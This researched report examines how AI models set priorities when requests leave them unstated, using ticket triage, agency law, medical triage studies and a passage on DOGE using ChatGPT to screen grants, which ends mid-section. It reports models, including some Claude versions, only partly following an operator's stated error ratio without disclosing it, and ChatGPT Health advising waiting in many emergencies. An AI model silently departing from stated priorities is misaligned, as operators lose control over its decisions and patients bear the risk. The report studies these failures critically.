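# How an AI should act when a request quietly hands it the power to set priorities

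## What it means to hand over priorities without saying so

People often ask AI systems to sort, rank, plan or recommend without saying what should take priority. A manager pastes a list of support tickets into a chatbot and types "triage these", or a founder asks for a draft strategy. Both leave the AI to decide which outcomes, people or items count for more. This report calls the power to make that decision *priority-setting authority*, and it calls a request that passes this power to the AI without saying so an *unstated delegation*. The person making the request may not have meant to hand over that power.

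The AI in these cases is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on text and writes answers. When connected to other software, it can also send emails, book travel or edit files. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*, a term from law and economics. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a hypothetical principal who tells an AI to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, with some beach time and some "cool experiences". The principal gives no budget and no hint of whether comfort matters more than price. Within an hour, the AI has booked and paid for a trip that the principal loves.

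That happy ending matters, because many people hand over a choice to be rid of it, and an assistant that replies with a list of questions about beaches has failed them. But the assistant would have planned a different trip from the same request if it had weighed the priorities differently, and the traveller sees only the one it chose.

### A missing fact and a missing priority

An *underspecified request* leaves out something needed to settle what a correct result would be. Sometimes a fact is missing. "Send Maria the report" is unclear if the folder holds three reports, but the sender means one of them, and the dates or Maria's last email will probably show which. Other requests leave out a priority, and there may be no answer to find if nobody has decided what matters more. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw a similar line in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper,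 when they list the ways delegated tasks differ. One is subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference rather than objective fact. For a highly subjective task, such as designing a compelling logo, they expect that a human will typically have to specify the values and give several rounds of feedback.

Two support tickets illustrate the difference. Each is scored out of 10 for severity and for the number of customers affected. Ticket A scores 9 and 1, and ticket B scores 4 and 8. A simple way to rank them is to give severity a weight between 0 and 1, give the number of customers the remaining weight, and add the weighted scores.

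| Weight on severity | Score of A | Score of B | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.6 | 5.2 | A |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 | A |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | B |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | B |

With a weight of *w* on severity, A scores 1 + 8*w* and B scores 8 − 4*w*. They tie when *w* is 7/12, about 0.58, and A scores higher when *w* is above that. A closer look at the tickets won't settle the order, because it depends on the weight even if every score is accurate. Anyone who triages A and B has to choose a weight, or at least decide whether it is above or below 0.58.

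Equal weights may look like a way of not choosing, but they put B first. The weights a model in effect applies when nobody has told it which to use are its *default priorities*. It can have them without calculating any sum. If these two scores are all that matters, a list with A on top implies a severity weight above 0.58, whatever went on inside the model. (Hospital triage has a hidden number of its own, the cost ratio: how many times worse one kind of error is than the opposite kind.)

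The AI should first check whether someone has already set the priority. If the company has a written rule that severe faults come first, the AI can look it up as it would a filename. Past behaviour is weaker evidence. The AI can infer a pattern if a manager put severe tickets first on ten Mondays, but this Monday a large group of customers may be deciding whether to renew, which could change the manager's priorities.

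### Surface, limit, return

When the weight is missing, the AI has three better options than silently picking one. Suppose the list also contains ticket C, which scores 2 for severity and 1 for customers.

The AI can *surface* the choice, which means telling the user which priorities the answer rests on, or which choice among them is still open. It might reply, "A, then B, then C. I gave severity 70 per cent of the weight. If you'd give it less than about 58 per cent, B comes first." The manager gets a finished list and spends a few extra seconds reading it.

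It can *limit* itself, using the authority narrowly. "C goes last, since A and B score at least as high on both counts. I've started diagnostics on A and B and left their order open." Any weighting supports the first of those steps, and running diagnostics commits nobody to an order. The idea is older than language models. In 1999 the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read emails and proposed calendar appointments. When LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz's principle was to prefer "doing less" and doing it correctly. What counts as less depends partly on what the user can undo: Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is easy to reverse, with sending one or deleting a database. (For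 AI systems that act over many steps, the agreed bounds on sub-goals, side effects and unapproved steps make up the *scope of autonomy*.)

The AI can instead return the choice to the person entitled to make it. It might ask, "A is severe but affects few customers, while B is milder but affects many. Which matters more this week?" The person entitled to answer may not be the one typing. A support clerk will have an opinion, but if the company has promised customers certain response times, the decision may belong to the clerk's boss.

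### Who decides when the user keeps a veto

A manager may hand over the power to set priorities even if she can reorder the list whenever she likes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one to a principal, who can always overrule him. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because a project she chose blindly might be worse. His recommendation therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although he has no right to decide.

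Under this model, if the ticket manager studies the tickets closely enough to form her own view one time in ten, and the AI always produces a ranking, the AI's ranking stands in 90 per cent of cases. She keeps formal authority because she could have reversed any of those rankings, but she has lost most of her real authority.

How much she loses by that depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, the share of her best possible payoff that she can expect when the subordinate's preferred option goes ahead. With a congruence of 0.95, and ignoring the value of her time, she gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95, or about 96 per cent of the best she could have. With a congruence of 0.6 she gets 64 per cent. With no subordinate she gets 10 per cent, since in this model an uninformed principal does nothing. So a badly matched assistant is still far better than none, and a busy person who accepts its ranking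 is behaving sensibly. But she can't tell from the ranking whether she is getting 96 per cent or 64. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and people type "triage these" in much the same conditions.

The subordinate in the model has interests of his own, such as perks and a career. A chatbot has no career, but a steady tilt towards severity, left over from training, has the same effect on the list as a motive would. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) argues more generally that training leads an AI model to act as though it were maximising implicit preferences, which may differ from the user's and which the user does not directly control, even where the user can veto every action.

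They also show why people go along with it. In one of their examples, a user must choose between two styles for an email. The right style earns her 5 points and the wrong one loses her 10. Thinking it through always gives the right answer but takes away 4 points for the effort, leaving a net gain of 1. Asking an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time takes away only 1 point, leaving an expected net gain of 2.5. A rational user therefore asks the AI instead of thinking it through, even though her chance of sending the right email falls from 100 to 90 per cent. Asking is the better choice only because the email has a right style and she knows the AI's success rate. She has no success rate to rely on when choosing between tickets A and B.

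### What an agent may reasonably assume

Courts have long had to interpret vague instructions to agents. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces the American rule, section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law. Under this rule, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, "as the agent reasonably understands" them. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context.

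An agent has considerable discretion over details the principal leaves open. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a courier. The agent may choose one. The casebook gives an example that exceeds this discretion. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books and authorizes him to sign the purchase contract. The seller turns out to be Paul's old school bully, who has slipped in a clause that would send Paul's claims over the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, because a reasonable person wouldn't think Paul had delegated that decision, even though the clause is part of the paperwork he did delegate.

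In the ticket example, the rule favours going ahead with the work. "Triage these" plainly implies permission to put the tickets in some order, but much less plainly implies permission to decide that customers with rare problems will always wait. That could happen over a few months if the AI gives severity a low enough weight.

Agency law is only an analogy here, because a computer program cannot legally be an agent, as Kleinberger (2011) states in his textbook. Riedl and Desai add that human agents can be liable when they overstep. Someone who spends $150 on a $100 errand may owe the extra $50, but software has no such liability to deter it. Desai and Riedl therefore treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and leave engineers to work out how.

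Writing better instructions helps only up to a point. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the finding that people routinely can't write what economists call a complete contingent contract, one that covers every possible state of the world. They don't foresee every situation, or drafting terms for it costs too much, or they can't describe what they want in words a court could check. An order for 100 pounds of peas by Tuesday looks complete until a hurricane wipes out the crop. The paper extends the point to reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's actions during training. People also sometimes leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when they know more. A manager may well have good reason to see the tickets ranked before she decides what matters.

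Human contracts work anyway because shared norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker paid for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, though nothing in her contract requires it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. In their variations, the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, or the vase is sacred. "Don't break things" then no longer settles the matter, because someone has to decide how much delay the vase is worth. Tickets A and B raise the same problem. Ordinary norms would put a gas leak ahead of a typo, but they give little guidance on whether one severe fault should come before many mild ones.

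Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* sets a stricter standard than agency law. Users must be able to choose which activities they delegate and to revoke that permission, and delegation goes wrong when authority comes from default settings or broad consent without meaningful user control. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out a lot of harmless help, including the overnight courier. It fits better when the AI keeps acting in the background and its defaults accumulate without the user noticing.

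### When a question is worth its cost

As a basic test, an AI should stop and ask when the chance of choosing the wrong priorities, multiplied by the harm that would result, exceeds the burden of asking.

Suppose the AI is inclined to put A first and estimates a 20 per cent chance that the manager would want B. If the order is wrong, her team wastes 180 minutes, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 180, or 36 minutes. Answering a question would take her 6 minutes, including the interruption, so the AI should ask. Suppose instead that it is equally unsure about the order of two points on a slide, which would take 5 minutes to fix. The expected loss is then 1 minute, so the AI should choose without asking. A rule based on confidence alone would treat the two cases alike, because the AI is 80 per cent confident in both. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of fixed confidence thresholds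 in *Value of Information*.

This simple calculation assumes, among other things, that nobody corrects the mistake. If the manager reads the ranking before her team starts work and can fix it in 5 minutes, the expected loss on the tickets also falls to 1 minute, and a 6-minute question wastes her time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REVOIR that allows for such corrections. It estimates the value of asking first and the value of acting now and perhaps being corrected later, and asks only if asking comes out higher. In a test on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 percentage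 points. Another language model simulated the users, so the test is weak evidence of how much real people mind being asked. A later correction also depends on the manager spotting the mistake, and for that she needs to see the weight behind the ranking, not just a list with A on top.

The test also assumes that the answer will be right. A theorem in *CAPTURE* (2026) drops that assumption for a choice between two options. It shows that asking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds the burden of the question, as a share of the loss from an error, plus the error rate of the answer. In the ticket example, the burden is 6/180, or about 3 per cent. If the manager's answer is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 8 per cent and the AI should still ask. If it is wrong 18 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 21 per cent and the AI shouldn't ask. The theorem doesn't establish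 which error rate is more realistic. How the AI phrases the question probably matters a lot. Few managers could say offhand what weight severity deserves, but most could look at A and B and say which one they'd want fixed first.

The AI needs evidence, such as the manager's earlier rankings, to arrive at the 20 per cent estimate. With no idea what she wants, it might treat every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and it would then conclude that there is a 58 per cent probability that B should lead. If it is overconfident, it will skip questions that it ought to ask, and the formula won't reveal the error. The burden of asking also varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out long tasks, counts both interruption and delay as part of that burden, and cites earlier research showing that the harm from an interruption depends on when it comes.

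The assumption about loss is the hardest to remove. The example measured loss in staff minutes, which was already a choice about what matters. The customer behind ticket A might measure it in days without a working product, and on that scale even a small chance of error would justify a question. The manager spends time answering questions, while her customers bear much of the harm from a wrong guess. An AI that counts only her minutes sets a priority before it ranks any tickets, and it will ask too seldom from the customers' point of view.

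## Emergency triage when nobody says which error is worse

Medical triage raises the same problem as the support tickets. A patient with a dangerous condition who is told to wait may die, while one sent to hospital unnecessarily loses a night, may get a large bill, and takes up time a doctor could have spent on somebody sicker. Whoever does triage has to decide how many unneeded hospital visits are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. A person who types symptoms into a chatbot and asks whether to go to hospital leaves that decision to the chatbot.

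### ChatGPT Health and its missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that began two days later. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as blood results. The researchers then made 960 cases by varying each version in 16 ways, changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles such as poor insurance, or adding a remark like a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious. For each case, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently set the correct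 level, or two neighbouring levels where either was reasonable.

In 64 cases the only correct answer was the emergency department, but in 33 of them, or 52 per cent, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 83 of the 128 cases that needed only monitoring at home, though it sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

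The 33 missed emergencies were among 64 cases, all variants of four vignettes about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the misses. The tool missed none of 128 further cases of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction. Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's authors, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble came in more complicated cases with an "element of time". In its explanation of the asthma case, the tool identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

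So the tool had the relevant fact and still advised waiting. The cases where the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a visit within 24 to 48 hours are stronger evidence of a bias. In those cases, the tool chose the less urgent option 73 per cent of the time, although nobody had told it to favour either one.

OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and the test allowed none. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format mattered by running the original vignettes through six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The share of under-triaged answers on the four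 emergency vignettes changed a lot.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Patient's own style | One of four letters | 21% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |

Every free-text answer counted as a miss had told the patient to be seen that day. Across all 60 vignettes, 60 per cent of free-text answers made urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, for example "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". The scorers had to reduce each of these conditional plans to one letter. A physician who audited a sample disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

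These results make 52 per cent a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed real emergencies. They don't show that the tool is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, and those models generated new answers for each format, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. In most runs under every format, the models recommended less urgent care than the emergency department for the asthma case without test results. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much risk of a worsening attack a doctor will accept to spare the patient a trip. The physicians disagreed about the standard, and the prompt didn't specify one.

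### From a probability to a referral

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same cases to find out whether the tool had failed to detect the danger or had detected it but set the bar for referral too high. They separated the probability that the patient has an emergency from the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unneeded referral.

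Let *p* be the probability of an emergency and *r* the cost ratio. Count an unneeded referral as a cost of 1, so that a missed emergency costs *r*. Keeping the patient at home does harm only if there is an emergency, so its expected cost is *p* × *r*. Sending the patient in is a waste only if there isn't one, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Referral is the better choice when

*p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(1 + *r*).

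| Cost ratio | Refer when the probability of an emergency is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% |

Suppose two doctors agree that a patient has a 12 per cent chance of an emergency. One thinks a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and keeps the patient at home, while the other thinks it is 10 times as bad and sends the patient in. Hospitals already settle such differences in advance for some conditions. Yamin and colleagues point out that in their protocols for stroke, sepsis and heart attacks, hospitals deliberately accept false alarms to miss fewer cases. They also say that no single ratio is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably differ.

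The formula covers a choice between two actions. ChatGPT Health had four to choose from, with three boundaries between them, and wrongly advising a visit within weeks does a different amount of harm from wrongly advising one tomorrow. A single cost ratio therefore covers only the most dangerous part of the original test.

### Recovering a model's cost ratio from its answers

Yamin and colleagues recover a model's default cost ratio by asking about each case twice, in separate conversations. One example is a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and now feels fine. In the first conversation they ask only for the probability that he needs emergency care now, and in the second only for a yes or no on whether he should go. The first question mentions no costs or actions, to keep the model from adjusting its estimate to fit a decision.

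After many cases, the ratio can be calculated from the probability at which a model's answers change from "no" to "yes". If a model refers nearly everyone it puts above 20 per cent and almost nobody below, its threshold is 0.2, and solving the formula for the ratio gives *r* = (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4. Real answers are less consistent, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which allows for some inconsistency near the threshold, and calculated the ratio from that. To check the inferred rule, they counted how often each model's decisions matched it. Agreement was generally between 80 and 100 per cent.

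The main comparison excluded 384 cases in which physicians saw an urgent problem but weren't sure the patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately. That left 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. A wider set of 1,248 cases also included the 384 borderline cases, which were counted as emergencies, and the textbook cases.

They first checked whether the models could distinguish emergencies from non-emergencies, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen emergency than to a randomly chosen non-emergency. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The four models in the main comparison, GPT-5-mini (the model behind ChatGPT Health), GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored between 0.95 and 0.99. On the wider set they scored between 0.88 and 0.94.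 AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so it can be high even when the model refers far too few or far too many patients.

Their decisions differed much more than their rankings. ChatGPT Health caught about 48 per cent of emergencies and sent about 10 per cent of the patients who didn't need emergency care to get it. By default, the other model families caught 94 to 100 per cent of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28 per cent.

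An assistant at one end of those ranges would catch 94 per cent of emergencies with 12 per cent false alarms, and one at the other end would catch all of them with 28 per cent. On the 576 cases, the first would miss 4 emergencies and send 61 people in needlessly, while the second would miss none but send in 143 needlessly. The second is better only if one missed emergency is worse than about 20 wasted visits. Plenty of people would say it is, but a hospital with patients waiting in corridors might not.

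ChatGPT Health's low rate of emergency referrals could be defensible if someone had chosen it. OpenAI reports in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. If one in a thousand of them made an unnecessary trip to an emergency department, that would be 300,000 trips a week. One in nine cases in the main test was an emergency, but the share among ordinary health questions is surely far smaller, so false alarms would account for more of the total harm. However, OpenAI never published how much worse it considers a missed emergency than a false alarm, and a low referral rate that nobody chose deserves less deference than one that a health service adopted after weighing the consequences.

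The researchers also compared the defaults of six models at three levels of reasoning, or how much the model works through in text before answering. The 18 recovered ratios varied a good deal, both between models and between reasoning levels of the same model. A hospital that turned reasoning down to save money could change its triage policy without knowing it.

All 18 defaults put more weight on missed emergencies than on unneeded visits. This seems inconsistent with ChatGPT Health's record, and part of the explanation may be that the method compares a model's decisions with the model's own probabilities. Most of the models ranked patients well but estimated probabilities badly. Suppose a model estimates a 10 per cent chance of an emergency for patients who turn out to have one 30 per cent of the time, and refers everyone above that point. Its recovered ratio is 9, but the ratio based on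 the patients' actual outcomes is about 2.3. A recovered default shows how a model treats its own estimates, so it overstates how cautious the model is in practice if those estimates are too low.

Yamin and colleagues give two caveats. A single threshold doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses, because a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies at the same rate of false alarms. The gap was much smaller on the wider set. They suggest that the tool may not have followed any single consistent ratio. They also couldn't reproduce the tool, because OpenAI had withdrawn the version tested in January and never disclosed its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) or its safeguards. So the claim that the tool's priorities were more at fault than its medical knowledge rests on using GPT-5-mini as a stand-in.

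Newer systems make fewer of these errors, at least on some tests. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* announced a rebuilt service in July 2026, running on later models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared answers to questions about breathing problems and found under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. Over all 150 answers per model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged least and did not over-triage more than the others. Moving the threshold for calling a case urgent reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a model that makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other must be assessing the cases more accurately. That accuracy can improve without the model's priorities being any better chosen.

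### What changes when someone states the ratio

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which ratio to use. The seven ratios they tried ranged from treating an unnecessary visit as 100 times worse than a missed emergency to the reverse. One version of the prompt listed a cost of 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost.

When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a ratio of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies it correctly sent to hospital rose by roughly 50 per cent, with no rise in unneeded referrals. On the wider set, the share rose by roughly 30 per cent, with slightly more unneeded referrals. A sentence about how to weigh the two errors produced these changes without any retraining or medical teaching.

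Models varied in steerability, meaning how closely their decisions followed stated priorities. When they reasoned before answering, GPT and DeepSeek models closely followed the requested ratio of importance between missed emergencies and unneeded visits across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their decisions, however extreme the instruction. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction at every reasoning level but not far enough, especially when told that a missed emergency mattered a tenth as much as an unneeded visit, or a hundred times as much.

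Full obedience may not be best. A model that only partly follows an instruction to give missed emergencies almost no weight may protect a patient from a reckless operator. But the same model also only partly followed an instruction to be extremely careful, so a hospital with good reasons for a ratio of 100 would get less caution than it asked for, without being told. A model that is going to depart from a stated ratio should tell the hospital, so the hospital can decide whether to use a different model.

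A hospital doesn't have to rely on the model to follow instructions about which error is worse. Yamin and colleagues describe an alternative in which clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and state, as a ratio, how much worse one error is than the other. Software then finds the probability threshold that minimizes the total errors on those cases, weighted by that ratio, and applies it to the model's estimates. If the model's probabilities run low, the fitted threshold will also be low, and the referrals will be roughly right. This works as long as the model still ranks patients well and the local mix of patients doesn't drift. It also leaves a written number that a patient, a regulator or a new head of department could question.

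### Choosing between patients

So far the only question has been whether one person should go to hospital. Triage also means choosing between people, when there is one ventilator or one kidney and two patients who need it. The priorities then include fairness, so a single number for how much worse one error is than the other can't express them.

*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) starts from the fact that medical standards change with circumstances. In normal times hospitals tend to treat the sickest first, but in a crisis such as a pandemic, official guidance shifts towards those most likely to survive. Suppose a weak patient has a 20 per cent chance of survival, a stronger one has 60 per cent, and a ventilator would multiply either chance by 1.5. A hospital trying to save the most lives would give it to the stronger patient, which yields chances of 20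 and 90 per cent, an average of 55. A hospital that gives priority to the worst-off would accept a lower average of 45 to raise the weaker patient's chance from 20 to 30 per cent.

A rule that switches abruptly between these aims can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital is in crisis whenever its welfare score is below 40, and it scores welfare by the average chance in a crisis and by the worst-off patient's chance otherwise. If it assumes a crisis, it treats the strong patient and scores 55, which means there is no crisis. If it assumes normal times, it treats the weak patient and scores 30, which means there is one. Echenique and colleagues avoid this by gradually increasing the weight on the worst-off as overall welfare rises. In their simplest version, the score is the average divided by (1 + average − lowest chance), with chances written as fractions. Treating the strong patient then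 scores 0.41 and treating the weak patient scores 0.39, so the strong patient gets the ventilator. If the weak patient's starting chance were 40 per cent instead of 20, the weak patient would get it, by 0.60 to 0.52.

An AI asked to rank two patients usually can't see how many ventilators the hospital has left or how many patients are on their way. The right priority depends on both, so an existing hospital policy is a better guide than any default.

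Language models have defaults when nobody sets the priorities. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. Each dilemma offered two medically defensible actions that served different values: the patient's benefit, the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, or justice in sharing scarce resources. The models had to reply with a single letter. Every model favoured justice most, choosing it in 57 to 70 per cent of the dilemmas where it was an option.

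The researchers split justice into four meanings: helping those in greatest need, correcting disadvantage, sharing equally, and producing the most benefit overall. The models' choices mostly reflected equal sharing, which in this study meant reluctance to spend a disproportionate part of the budget on one patient's very expensive therapy. Their choices reflected need much less often. That could matter a great deal to someone with a rare disease, whose treatment may cost over two million dollars a dose and who may have no other option.

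Who made the decision also had a strong effect. When the case described an individual as deciding, rather than a committee, the odds that OpenAI's GPT models chose the action respecting autonomy were nearly six times as high. A user who writes "the committee has to decide" may therefore be setting priorities without meaning to. Nearly all the dilemmas involving justice had a committee in charge, so the headline result, a preference for justice, may partly reflect a habit of answering committees the way committees are expected to think.

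*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found a sharper difference between models and people. In its scenario, one kidney is available for two patients, one of whom has a history of drinking, smoking or drug use that may have contributed to the illness. In an earlier human study, 67.6 per cent of participants gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Reasoning models did so 9.4 per cent of the time and non-reasoning models 24.7 per cent, and most of the 19 configurations chose at random in nearly every response. Models and people held the patient about equally responsible for the behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5), but models thought it more unfair to let that behaviour affect the decision (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

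The models may well have the better view. Many ethicists would refuse to ration kidneys by blame, and Hosseini and colleagues say there is no consensus that anyone should. But a clinician who sees a model agree about responsibility could easily expect it to agree about who should get the kidney. The clinician also can't assume that models choose at random by default, since Llama-4-Scout almost always chose the patient without the history, and GPT-5.4-mini chose the patient with the history about a fifth of the time.

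Some rankings don't reflect a stable priority. In Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues' *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), models compared emergency patients, and households seeking housing help, two at a time. Sometimes a model put A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No fixed set of weights can produce that circle. Turning the comparisons into a list means breaking the circle somewhere, so a patient's place may depend on how the software breaks ties. Llama models produced the fewest circles, while Qwen models gave the most similar lists when the researchers repeated the exercise. A hospital would want both qualities, and would still have to check for bias, since a model can consistently treat one group badly.

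### What to ask, and whom

A triage assistant needs facts and a ratio of how much worse one error is than the other, and it should usually get them from different people. The patient has the facts, or can find them: whether the inhaler helped, what the glucose meter reads, whether the pain has come back. Models could be better at asking. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) traces this weakness to training, which rewards a model for continuing text and pleasing users but gives it little reason to notice what the patient left out. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found GPT-5.5 Instant less likely than older models to miss warning signs or skip a question it needed to ask. That is progress on gathering facts, but neither this announcement nor the July one gives a ratio for weighing the errors.

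A frightened patient is the wrong person to ask for the ratio. Few people with chest pain at midnight could say how many wasted trips are as bad as one missed heart attack, and their answer would also affect strangers in the queue. A hospital or health service can set the ratio beforehand with its clinicians, using reviewed cases and what it knows about how full its wards are. When a clinician uses the assistant directly, the assistant can show which ratio it is applying and let the clinician change it within the service's policy. A consumer chatbot often has no health service behind it, so the company that runs it is choosing the ratio, even if unintentionally, and should publish it.

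Patients still have a say, because they carry most of the risk and can refuse the advice. The assistant can tell them which error it considers worse by saying, "There's perhaps a one in eight chance this is an emergency. I'd go now, because missing one would be much worse than a wasted trip." A dying patient who wants to stay at home can then weigh the two errors differently. Disclosure also protects patients when a payer or a crowded hospital has given missed emergencies little weight relative to wasted trips to save money, which patients couldn't detect from the advice alone.

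Patients may need that protection more than doctors do, because they are less able to spot a mistake and may receive more of them. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* compared answers to the same 24 dangerous cases when the prompts were written in different styles. Under-triage occurred in 10 answers to patient-style prompts, 6 to general-physician-style prompts and 3 to specialist-style prompts. The sample is small and the estimates are imprecise, so the pattern may not hold.

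In an emergency, the main drawback of asking a question is the delay, and a question is pointless if no answer could change the advice. If missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the assistant should refer anyone whose risk is above 9.1 per cent. If a patient's risk is 60 per cent and the most reassuring answer would only lower it to 30, the assistant should tell the patient to seek emergency care now. If the risk is 12 per cent and a normal reading would lower it to 4, the reading is worth getting, but the assistant should still tell the patient to go until the reading arrives, because 12 is above the threshold.

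The order of advice matters as well as its content. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a message from someone with heart disease who reported chest tightness and wondered whether it was anxiety. The model's answer was that the symptoms fitted anxiety, followed by a list of warning signs that would justify emergency care. Clinicians marked this as a mistake because the symptoms already called for emergency care, but that advice came second and was conditional on the warning signs.

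Conditional advice can be safe if it defaults to the cautious option when the patient doesn't supply the missing information. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, models told the diabetic patient who had given no test results to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. A patient who has no meter or is too ill to type again would still know to go to the emergency department.

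## Government cuts decided by terms the prompt did not define

A government that cuts grants and contracts may cancel something it needed or keep paying for something it didn't. As in triage, officials must decide which mistake is worse, but also what the cuts are for. They usually describe that purpose in ordinary words such as "essential" or "related to diversity", which cover far more projects on one reading than on another. In spring 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump set up to cut spending, put words like these into prompts at two federal agencies and left language models to work out what the words meant.

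### Which humanities grants related "at all to DEI"

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds scholarship, archives, museums and public education. In the first three days of April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

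A January 2025 executive order required agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. DOGE staff members Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before.

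Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". For each grant, he gave ChatGPT the short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually, begin with "Yes." or "No.", and fit a brief explanation into less than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never opened the grant applications.

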